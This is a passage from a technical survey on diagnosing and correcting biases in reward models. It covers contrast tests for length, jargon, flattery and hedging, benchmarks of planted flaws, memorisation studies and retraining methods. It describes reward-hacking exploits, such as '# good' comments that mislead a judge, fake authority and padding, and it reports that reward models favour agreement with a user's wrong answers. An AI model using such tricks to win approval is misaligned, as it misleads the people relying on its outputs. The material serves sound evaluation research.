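### Training a model to explain decisions

A list of biases for a topic doesn't say why one particular response beat another. In RewardExplainer, He and colleagues train a small language model, the explainer, to answer that question for a chosen reward model. The explainer reads a prompt and two ranked responses, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might account for the ranking. Training has four steps:

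1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 response pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer then makes four attempts at explaining each of 4,000 pairs, with enough randomness to produce different candidates.
3. Each candidate undergoes two tests, using the phrase-anchored rewriting described earlier. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.
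4. For each pair, the explanations that pass both tests form a chosen set, M⁺, and an equal number of the others form a rejected set, M⁻. The explainer learns to favour the chosen set.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(M⁺) / π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻) / π₀(M⁻))])

Here π is the probability the explainer assigns to a set of explanations, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this step, and β is 0.1. The loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, but it replaces the difference in scores with how far the explainer has shifted towards the chosen explanations and away from the rejected ones.

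The researchers then obtained three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. The table shows the results for the reward model FsfairX, with an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. For the fixed attributes, GPT-4o picked three from Jiang and colleagues' list for each pair.

| Source of the explanations | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
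|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer, imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer, trained on test outcomes | 65% | 59% | 48% |

An explainer trained only to imitate its teacher did slightly worse than the teacher, so the improvement came from training on the test outcomes. For two other reward models, the best explainers passed both tests 41 and 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 and 38 per cent for GPT-4o.

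### Why more than half of the explanations fail

The 48 per cent is 436 of 900 explanations, the full set for all pairs. The total therefore seems to include explanations that the procedure screens out before rewriting because the behaviour is not clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response. This would explain the very low figures for fixed attributes. Only 27 per cent of those explanations passed the addition test, although edits with random effects would raise a score about half the time.

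A rough calculation separates the two kinds of failure. If the tests were independent for the explanations that reached them, multiplying the pass rates for each test and dividing by the rate for passing both would give the share that reached them. That share is 79 per cent for the trained explainer, 56 per cent for GPT-4o and 37 per cent for fixed attributes. In all three groups, explanations that reached a test would then have passed it between 74 and 83 per cent of the time. The tests are probably not fully independent, so these figures are rough. But they suggest that the explainer mainly learned to name real differences between two responses, and improved less at picking the differences that affect the score. Broad attributes such as clarity may do badly partly because both responses have them to some degree.

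An untested explanation from the best version is slightly more likely to fail a test than to pass it. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' method, the explainer needs no rewriting to produce explanations, but a developer still has to test an explanation before relying on it.

Passing both tests is not proof either, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. In one example, a user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The lower-scoring response says four, and adding a description of the object's physical structure raised its score by 5.73 points. Removing such a description from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by only 0.69. The large gain may reflect a more correct answer, since an accurate description of a MacBook contradicts the claim that it has legs.

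In a more convincing example, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and arrives at 24, while the other just gives 4. Both answers are wrong, so correctness cannot explain the difference in scores. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short response raised its score by 1.31 points, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. Here the reward model does seem to give higher scores for visible working, even when the working is wrong.

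### Training and evaluating on the same kind of test

Training rewards the explainer for explanations that pass the add and remove tests, and the main evaluation reuses those tests. Suppose a rewriter also adds useful content when asked to add "explicit structure", and cuts useful content when asked to remove structure. Explanations about structure would then pass both tests even if the reward model's scores depended only on content, and training would teach the explainer to produce more of them. He and colleagues use new response pairs and a different rewriter for the evaluation, which guards against memorised pairs and the quirks of one rewriter. But both rewriters come from OpenAI and may change content in the same way.

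Other measures also improved. When GPT-5 mini used the explanations to guess which response the reward model had preferred, it was right 92 per cent of the time with the trained explainer's and 75 per cent with GPT-4o's. This shows that the explanations distinguish the responses, but not that the difference they describe caused the higher score. Edits written by people, or a double rewrite like RATE's, would be a more independent check.

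To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 response pairs on which the reward model had disagreed with human raters, and kept the explanations that passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered these explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left the six suspected biases mentioned earlier, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and overly decisive wording.

The search was partly guided toward known biases. The prompt given to GPT-4o for the initial explanations lists possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, and about a fifth of the training pairs came from collections built to expose known biases. Finding those biases again suggests that they affect this reward model, but it is weak evidence that the explainer can discover unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues took more care to avoid such hints. Later, He and colleagues retrained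 the reward models on examples of the suspected biases.

### Patterns in a dataset

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show a language model examples without their labels and ask it to write each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. They run the programs on a larger sample and keep patterns that are significantly linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another.

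A pattern can be correlated with a label in the data without a model relying on it. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the odds that the sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern like this, Ravuru and Srivastava remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model checks the meaning. Of the ten patterns in this collection, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

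For RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the stages that find patterns in the data and did not test a reward model. Their results therefore show which surface features correlate with the preferred responses in that test set. Reward models may differ in whether they use these features, so each feature is only a candidate for a contrast test.

Writing patterns as programs makes them easy to check on thousands of responses. A program can detect triple spaces, but it cannot verify whether an official really said the words in a quotation. The method is also limited to patterns that occur in the data.

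### Scoring every one-token answer

If answers are short enough, a tester can score every possible one instead of relying on proposals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000. The paper calls the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal.

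No rewriter is involved, so there are no off-target changes. Because all the answers respond to the same prompt, the ranking also determines the reward model's preference between any two of them. For a Gemma vocabulary, that is about 33 billion comparisons.

One model with two billion parameters scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "wonder" at 4.09. Its lowest-scoring tokens included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and "blacks", both at −9.25. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training them to avoid harmful content. Researchers can find such a result without first suspecting a particular word. The rankings also differed greatly between models, even between some from the same developer.

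A ranking does not show why one token scores higher than another, because most tokens differ in several ways at once. For example, the researchers found that reward models overvalue common tokens, so a word may rank highly partly because it is frequent. Some tokens, however, happen to form minimal pairs. In the two-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored 0.22 to 0.25 points higher than the two lower-case versions, which differ from each other only by a leading space.

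In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) combined the same kind of search with word lists that psychologists had already rated. They found significant differences between ten reward models along several dimensions of human values, and traced such biases to the language models that developers had built the reward models from. The word lists help to interpret the rankings, but they also reintroduce categories chosen in advance.

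One-token answers leave out most of what reward models normally score, such as padding, invented quotations and faulty chains of reasoning, and they are unlike the full responses in typical training data. Scoring every two-token answer to one prompt would take about 66 billion scores with a Gemma vocabulary. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues use an optimisation method that looks for high and low scores without trying every combination, so it may miss the true extremes.

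## What have contrast tests found in current reward models?

Automated searches can find features that nobody suspected, such as triple spaces, but most tests of reward models check for a suspected bias, such as one toward length or flattery. Two studies from 2026 conferences cover the widest range of attributes. One compares reward models with people, and the other mostly uses questions with known answers.

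### Five attributes, judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list-style structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where vague answers are clearly poor. GPT-4o wrote the pairs using RATE's double rewrite, and three people judged each pair.

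They then calculated two rates. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the attribute and 0 if it prefers the other. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of the three people. With N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The table gives averages for four reward models, all trained on the preference dataset that the developer Skywork released in 2024. The last column shows how often an individual rater disagreed with the majority, calculated from the published agreement rates.

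| Attribute | Models prefer more of it | People prefer more of it | Models disagree with majority | One rater disagrees with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 28% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% | 26% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 23% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often than models | over 50% | 14% |

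Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The limit for length can be calculated from that average and the figures for the other four attributes.

A high skew rate does not prove that a model is at fault, because people may share the preference. The models preferred the more structured version in almost nine pairs out of ten, but so did people, and the models agreed with the majority more often than an individual rater did. A model can also be at fault when its skew rate is near 50 per cent, which looks like indifference. The models chose the version with more jargon about half the time, but people chose it in only a fifth of the pairs.

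A model and people can have the same skew rate and still disagree on individual pairs. If the model prefers the flattering version in the first 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the last 50, both have a skew rate of 50 per cent, but they disagree on every pair. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people in 40.6 per cent of pairs.

It helps to compare the miscalibration rate with the rate for two unrelated sets of choices. If the model's skew rate is s and people's is h, that rate is

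s × (1 − h) + h × (1 − s)

For jargon, the formula gives 49 per cent, and the models' actual rate was slightly higher, so their choices on these pairs gave no useful information about which version people would prefer. For length, the formula gives 53 per cent, so the models' choices were at least somewhat related to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models didn't have this bias, so a developer who replaced a reward model with one of these judges could have increased flattery.

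### How firm is the human reference?

The human raters agreed more on some attributes than on others. The agreement rates imply that all three raters chose the same version in about 57 per cent of the vagueness pairs, but in only 16 per cent of the length pairs. Three people choosing between two versions at random would be unanimous 25 per cent of the time. The raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity less likely, but they clearly had no strong shared view about most of the length pairs. A model's disagreements with them on length therefore matter less.

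The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew what the test was for, which may have made them more consistent and less tolerant of vague answers. Paid participants from an online platform labelled the pairs for the other attributes. The jargon instruction asked GPT-4o to write for a technically proficient audience, which might have liked the results better than these participants did.

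Some pairs also differ in more than the intended attribute. In the printed vagueness example, the vague answer groups its points under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in ordinary sentences. Since these reward models strongly favour structure, the layout may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

One possible explanation for the jargon result lies in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary responses, so a model can learn to reward it. When contrast pairs separate jargon from expertise, people mostly reject the jargon.

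### Five reward models on questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of human votes by using questions with correct answers. They tested three models from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test length, they collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems:

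- a concise correct answer, 171 words long on average
- an incorrect answer, 184 words long on average
- a verbose correct answer, 477 words long on average, which Llama 3.1 8B wrote by expanding the concise one

They then compared each correct answer with the incorrect one. A model that rewards only correctness should do equally well in both comparisons. The first two columns of results in the table show how often each model scored the correct answer higher. The other two come from the tests of hedging and user agreement described below the table.

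| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
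| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell the concise correct answer from the incorrect one. It almost certainly scored 83.7 per cent in the second comparison by choosing the longer answer rather than by judging correctness. The four newer models all did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and the AllenAI model lost 25 points.

These models preferred a wrong answer to the long correct one. That is harder to defend than preferring the concise solution, which a reader might reasonably do because 477 words is a lot for a school problem. Some of the drop may still come from the rewriting, since Llama 3.1 8B could have added confused or mistaken steps while keeping the final answer, and a good reward model should score those lower.

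### Hedging, agreement and answer order

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues wrote short answers to questions from four datasets. The plain version reads "The answer is" followed by an answer, and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a sound reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged incorrect ≥ plain incorrect

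All five models broke this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one was plain, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest Skywork model preferred the confident wrong answer in more than two-thirds of cases on every dataset. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already at about chance level on the plain answers.

Most of the models also preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, often nearly every time. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model chose the hedged wrong answer in only 0.7 per cent of cases. In one exception, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6 per cent of the time on a dataset of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong options. The penalty for hedging therefore varies with the subject as well as the model.

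The template makes this a very clean edit, but it covers only one way to express doubt. "I'm not entirely sure" gives no reason for the doubt, and a reward model might score a specific caveat differently. The added words also make a very short answer about twice as long or more.

To test for flattery, the researchers edited the question instead of the answer. They used only questions that the reward model had already answered correctly, and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no excess preference for flattery in reward models, but they tested a warmer and more agreeable tone, so their result does not rule out agreement with a user's factual errors.

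Deference to the user may not fully explain these results. The models already preferred the right answer without a suggestion, so agreement should have been 100 per cent when the user suggested that answer. It was 89.3 per cent for the Skywork Llama model and only 60.2 per cent for DeBERTa. The extra sentence evidently disrupts the scores even when it supports the right answer. Adding a sentence of similar length that makes no suggestion would show how much of the effect comes from deference.

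Another edit to the prompt changed the order of the options. In one version, the question ended with a phrase such as "The answer is either" and four options, with the correct one first or last. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the four newer models generally did better when it came first. On mathematics questions, the gap was 37.2 points for DeBERTa and 24.3 for the Skywork Llama model. The Skywork model's gap was only 1.8 points on a broad test of academic knowledge, so the effect of order varies widely even within one model.

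Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Because this was a correlation across existing responses and not a contrast test, an apparent preference for a language model's style may simply reflect that the model writes better answers, or answers on topics that tend to score higher.

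### Do reward models favour long answers?

These results on length seem hard to reconcile with one another or with Reber and colleagues' suggestion that much of the apparent length bias is an artifact of naive measurement. Much of the conflict comes from different standards of comparison.

Reber and colleagues test whether length changes the score at all. By that standard, the 60.1 per cent skew rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found is modest, since an indifferent model would have a rate of 50 per cent. With 89 usable pairs, the 95 per cent interval for a single model with a 60.1 per cent rate would run from about 50 to 70 per cent. Both groups used the double rewrite, and both results suggest that added length alone has a limited effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues still report a fault because people usually preferred the shorter version, and a reward model that is nearly neutral about length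 can fail to penalise padding as much as readers would.

Fein and colleagues' results also show that the correlation between length and score can misrepresent how a reward model responds to length. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the Skywork Llama model's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with length, yet the model became less accurate when the researchers lengthened the correct mathematics answers. The correlation is calculated across responses to different prompts, whose scores have no common baseline, and longer responses may also contain more useful content. When the researchers compared many responses to the same prompt, the correlations for the five models averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on general prompts and 0.08 on mathematics.

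The two studies also edit length differently. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the two rewrites have 56 and 117 words. Fein and colleagues' verbose answers are almost three times as long as concise answers that already explain the solution. A reward model might reward the first extra hundred words and penalise the next three hundred, so both findings could be true of the same model. Scoring each answer at five or six lengths would test this.

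The models also differ. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, is the only one with a strong preference for verbose answers. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove this preference, and Fein and colleagues think the curation may have gone too far. That is plausible, but they tested finished models, and the newer ones also differ from DeBERTa in size, architecture and the rest of their training data, so the results can't isolate the effect of curation.

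Overall, the evidence indicates that length still affects current reward models' preferences when it should not. The direction of the effect depends on the model, the task and the kind of text added, so the evidence does not support a general claim that these models prefer long answers.

### Benchmarks built from controlled variation

Several benchmarks apply the same idea at a larger scale, using fixed sets of responses that anyone can score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts, with both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the paper's opening example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding another clause to the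 wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

Three styles of correct response and three of incorrect response make nine comparisons for each prompt. Liu and colleagues average them in three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

In 2024, one of the best reward models chose the correct response in only 46.6 per cent of the hard comparisons, which is below chance. Scores have since risen a great deal. The table gives results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses for comparison. It also includes the baseline from *Patterning in Practice*, which is a model trained on Skywork's 2024 data.

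| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the 2024 data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best model performs almost as well on hard comparisons as on easy ones, so the strongest reward models no longer typically perform below chance. The smaller models and those trained on older data still depend heavily on style.

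All of these models do better when the correct response is the more elaborate one. This seems to contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that three of the same models penalise verbosity, but only one of the three easy comparisons changes length alone. Another changes only the formatting, and the third changes both. A model that scores extra words lower but headings higher could therefore still do better on the easy comparisons. The concise versions are also summaries, and those in the chat category have about 40 tokens, compared with 350 or more for the detailed ones. A summary that short must leave out content that readers may want. Separating the effects of length and formatting would require the full grid of nine results rather than the three averages.

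Edits such as the typos and paraphrases in Wu and colleagues' reWordBench can also change how a reward model ranks responses. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, the edits reduced its accuracy in every category of the original benchmark.

| Category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
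| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

This model lost between 5 and 12 points from paraphrasing alone. Some of the other edits are designed to mislead the model. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, without changing how either program runs. The results date from March 2025, before the Skywork-V2 models, and improvement on RM-Bench does not guarantee improvement on these edits. RM-Bench uses clean, fluent text in three familiar styles, whereas many of Wu and colleagues' edits produce text that looks damaged.

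Two newer benchmarks test for a wider range of faults. One is RewardHackBench, from *HARVE* (2026), which has 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories, some of them about law, policy and compliance. Each pair consists of a good response and a version with one planted flaw, such as a fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning, or an answer to a slightly different question. The flawed version keeps the length, structure and register of the good one. Bias tests usually change the surface and keep the quality the same, but these pairs do the opposite, so a model that judges by surface features can't tell which response is better.

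*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which runs the same bias tests on language models that write a verdict and on reward models that return a score. Testing both is useful because the two kinds of judge can have different faults, as the results on flattery showed.

### What reward models memorise

Contrast tests describe what a finished reward model prefers, but they give little information about how training produced that preference. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, study this with a third meaning of "counterfactual". They leave the responses as they are and change the training data, asking how well the model would have predicted a preference if it had never seen that pair. The measure comes from earlier research on language models, including *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each pair,

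counterfactual memorisation = average p when the pair is in the training data − average p when it is not

Here p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response people preferred. If p averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.90 without it, memorisation is 0.05, because the model could predict the preference nearly as well from other examples. If the averages are 0.85 and 0.35, memorisation is 0.50, and the model ranks the pair correctly only because it was trained on that pair.

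Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, 25 times on different subsets of the same data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They did this for two human preference datasets, of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and then looked for features that predicted how much the models memorised each pair.

On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex response. When people preferred the shorter one, the models usually had to memorise the pair to get it right. In one collection, the preferred responses in the most memorised pairs were often very brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models readily learned to favour responses that comply with a request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

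The models also learned facts about how the researchers had collected the data. One collection contained responses from 21 language models, and the language model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. This supports Fein and colleagues' suspicion that reward models respond to the style of particular language models. In the other, memorisation was high for participants from a second round of recruitment.

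More surprisingly, the models memorised many easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since memorisation would help more with close or controversial comparisons. In one collection, the training objective used the strength of the preference, which may have encouraged the models to memorise easy pairs. But they also did so in the other collection, where they had no direct access to preference strength.

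Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations. They did not edit the responses, so a short preferred response may be hard to predict for some reason other than its length. The estimates for unseen pairs also come from only five training runs each, although a smaller experiment with a larger model gave similar results.

The study gives a practical reason to write contrast pairs for new prompts. A reward model that has memorised many short preferred responses can look free of length bias on its training data and still favour longer responses on new prompts.

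### Which faults recur across models?

The penalty for hedging was the most consistent result across the five models Fein and colleagues tested. All five lost accuracy when the correct answer was hedged, and the four newer ones lost more than 20 points. All five also sometimes favored a user's wrong answer, and their accuracy changed with the order of the options. The size of these effects varied widely, and the preferred position differed between DeBERTa and the newer models. The effect of verbosity had no consistent direction.

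Agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained independently. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models learned from the same preference data, and three of Fein and colleagues' five came from the same developer and training procedure. A fault that appears in all of them may come from that shared source. Verhoeven and colleagues used different data and trained their own models, so their results on length add more to the evidence.

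Reward models trained with the same procedure can still behave differently. The two Skywork-V2 models with 8 billion parameters differ mainly in the language model they are built on. The Llama version scores higher on RewardBench 2 and on RM-Bench's hard comparisons (86.5 per cent against 70.1), and it loses less accuracy when correct mathematics answers become verbose. The Qwen version loses less accuracy to hedging and agrees less often with a user's wrong answer, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid training a language model to give in to its users might have reason to choose it.

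## What happens when contrasts are used to correct the reward model?

If contrast pairs show that a reward model favours jargon, correcting that preference should make the model choose plainer responses more often without changing its other preferences. The correction therefore also tests the diagnosis. If the targeted preference changes as predicted on new pairs, the original pairs probably identified a feature the model relies on. If several other preferences change too, the testers may have described the feature wrongly. A failed correction is harder to interpret because the correction method may have been too weak.

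Researchers have tried both retraining the reward model on edited pairs and changing its internal state while it scores a response.

### Training on edited pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited examples to the training data so that a spurious feature no longer correlates with the preferred response. Bharadwaj and colleagues start with training pairs in which neither response has the feature, then use GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They mix these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to limit the shift towards synthetic text, and fine-tune the reward model on the mixture.

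Correcting the reward models with contrasts lowered their average miscalibration rate, which measures disagreement with people, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. The average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery.

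Both increases were predictable from the original tests, which had found no excess preference for structure or flattery. The new pairs put lists and flattery only in rejected responses, so they trained the models to penalize features they had not overvalued. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection.

The form of the training pairs makes overcorrection likely. Suppose a reward model's score is a × quality + b × jargon, the chosen response is one unit higher in quality, and only the rejected response has jargon. The margin is then a − b. With a = 2 and b = 0, jargon already has no effect on the score, and the training loss is about 0.13. Lowering b to −1 reduces the loss to about 0.05, so training continues to push the model towards penalising jargon. Ordinary pairs in the mixture can counteract this pressure, but nothing in the edited pairs stops b from falling below zero.

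### Teaching the model what to ignore

*Crome*, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that do have such a stopping point. It uses two kinds of pair:

- **Causal pairs** teach sensitivity to quality. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then makes a response better or worse on one of them. The better version is labelled as preferred.
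- **Neutral pairs** teach indifference to everything else. These are the ties described earlier, which attach two responses to an unrelated question.

For the ties, training should minimise

−½ × [log σ(margin) + log σ(−margin)]

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the margin is zero. It rises to about 0.81 for a margin of 1 or −1, so a tie pulls the model back from either side. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large margins instead.)

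The method treats any feature that stays the same when the question changes as spurious, so nobody has to name the spurious features in advance. This is an advantage over Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, which corrects only the features on its list. But a feature that is useless in an answer to an unrelated question can still matter when the answer fits the question. For instance, a clear structure may help readers follow a correct explanation.

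The researchers trained reward models on a public preference dataset and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs to discourage reliance on spurious features. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and score each response separately.

| Training | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
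|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's whole advantage over RRM in this table comes from safety. Averaged over the other three categories, it is about one point worse. A second version, which compares two responses directly, did better. It averaged 87.8 per cent against 82.5 for RRM, with large gains in both safety and reasoning.

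Crome also beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of edit from Wu and colleagues' reWordBench, although it never trained on those edits. This supports the idea that ties can teach a reward model to ignore unnamed features. The improvement in robustness is smaller than that count suggests. In the version that compares responses directly, Crome started from a higher accuracy than RRM, and the edits lowered its accuracy by 19.8 per cent of the original value, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM.

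A model trained on the causal pairs alone did worse than every version that included neutral pairs, so the causal pairs did not fully teach the model what to ignore. The best type of neutral pair depended on the test. Pairs that used unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best method was to rewrite the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one, keep the rejected response's style, and label the rewrite and the chosen response a tie.

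### Would other training data have done as well?

A reward model might improve after retraining on edited responses only because it saw more data. He and colleagues tested for this when they used suspected biases from RewardExplainer to correct three reward models. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they added a bias to the rejected response and left the chosen one unchanged. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on an equal amount of general preference data.

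| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | General data | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before | General data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

FsfairX gains 7.6 points on RewardHackBench, but judging by the control, general data accounts for 4.6 of them and the targeted pairs for only about three. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs contribute more than general data, 5.3 points compared with 2.5. We should expect roughly this pattern if the diagnosis is right, because JudgeBiasBench tests for biases directly, whereas RewardHackBench tests for flaws planted in the content.

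The results by category fit the diagnosis less well. The suspected biases mostly concern surface and style, such as padding and prestigious language, but for RM-Mistral-7B, the general data did better than the targeted pairs in RewardHackBench's surface category (86.4 against 83.3 per cent) and slightly better in its style category. The targeted pairs did better on broken reasoning, flattery and off-topic answers. The surface difference is only about six test pairs and may be chance, but it does not support the claim that the targeted pairs specifically removed a reliance on surface features.

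The targeted pairs raised the Skywork model's score on RewardHackBench by only 0.4 points beyond the gain from general data, or about four test pairs. That model may have been less prone to these biases to begin with.

Research on text classifiers had already shown why such a control matters. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited sentence pairs helped classifiers on new kinds of data, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did. The edited pairs sometimes made classifiers less robust on difficult examples. The improvement was associated with a wider variety of word sequences in the training data.

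*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation of why counterfactual edits can fail to improve a classifier. An ideal edit changes every feature that determines the label and leaves the spurious ones alone, but real editors often change only the easiest feature. Suppose a positive film review praises the acting and the plot, and an editor makes it negative by changing only the comments on the acting. Praise for the plot now appears in both a positive and a negative example, so the classifier learns to give it less weight. Joshi and He prove for a simplified model that training on such incomplete edits can produce a larger error than training without edits, if the edited features are a small enough share of those that determine the label.

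Reward models should be less exposed to this problem. When two responses differ only in correctness, their relevance is the same and cancels out of the margin, so the pair does not directly change the weight for relevance. There is still an indirect effect, because once the model gives more weight to correctness, it will rank many ordinary pairs correctly for that reason alone, and those pairs will contribute less to learning about relevance. To test for this, researchers could train a reward model on edits to correctness only and measure whether its sensitivity to relevance falls.

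More varied edits may reduce the risk. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to make larger, more natural changes to film reviews while keeping some resemblance to the originals. In some settings, classifiers trained on these reviews did better than those trained on careful human edits. Good training pairs may therefore differ from good test pairs. A tester needs a minimal pair to find the cause of a change in score, but training on minimal pairs may expose a model to too few of the ways a quality can vary. Crome edits several qualities for each question, which should help.

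### Removing a direction from the internal state

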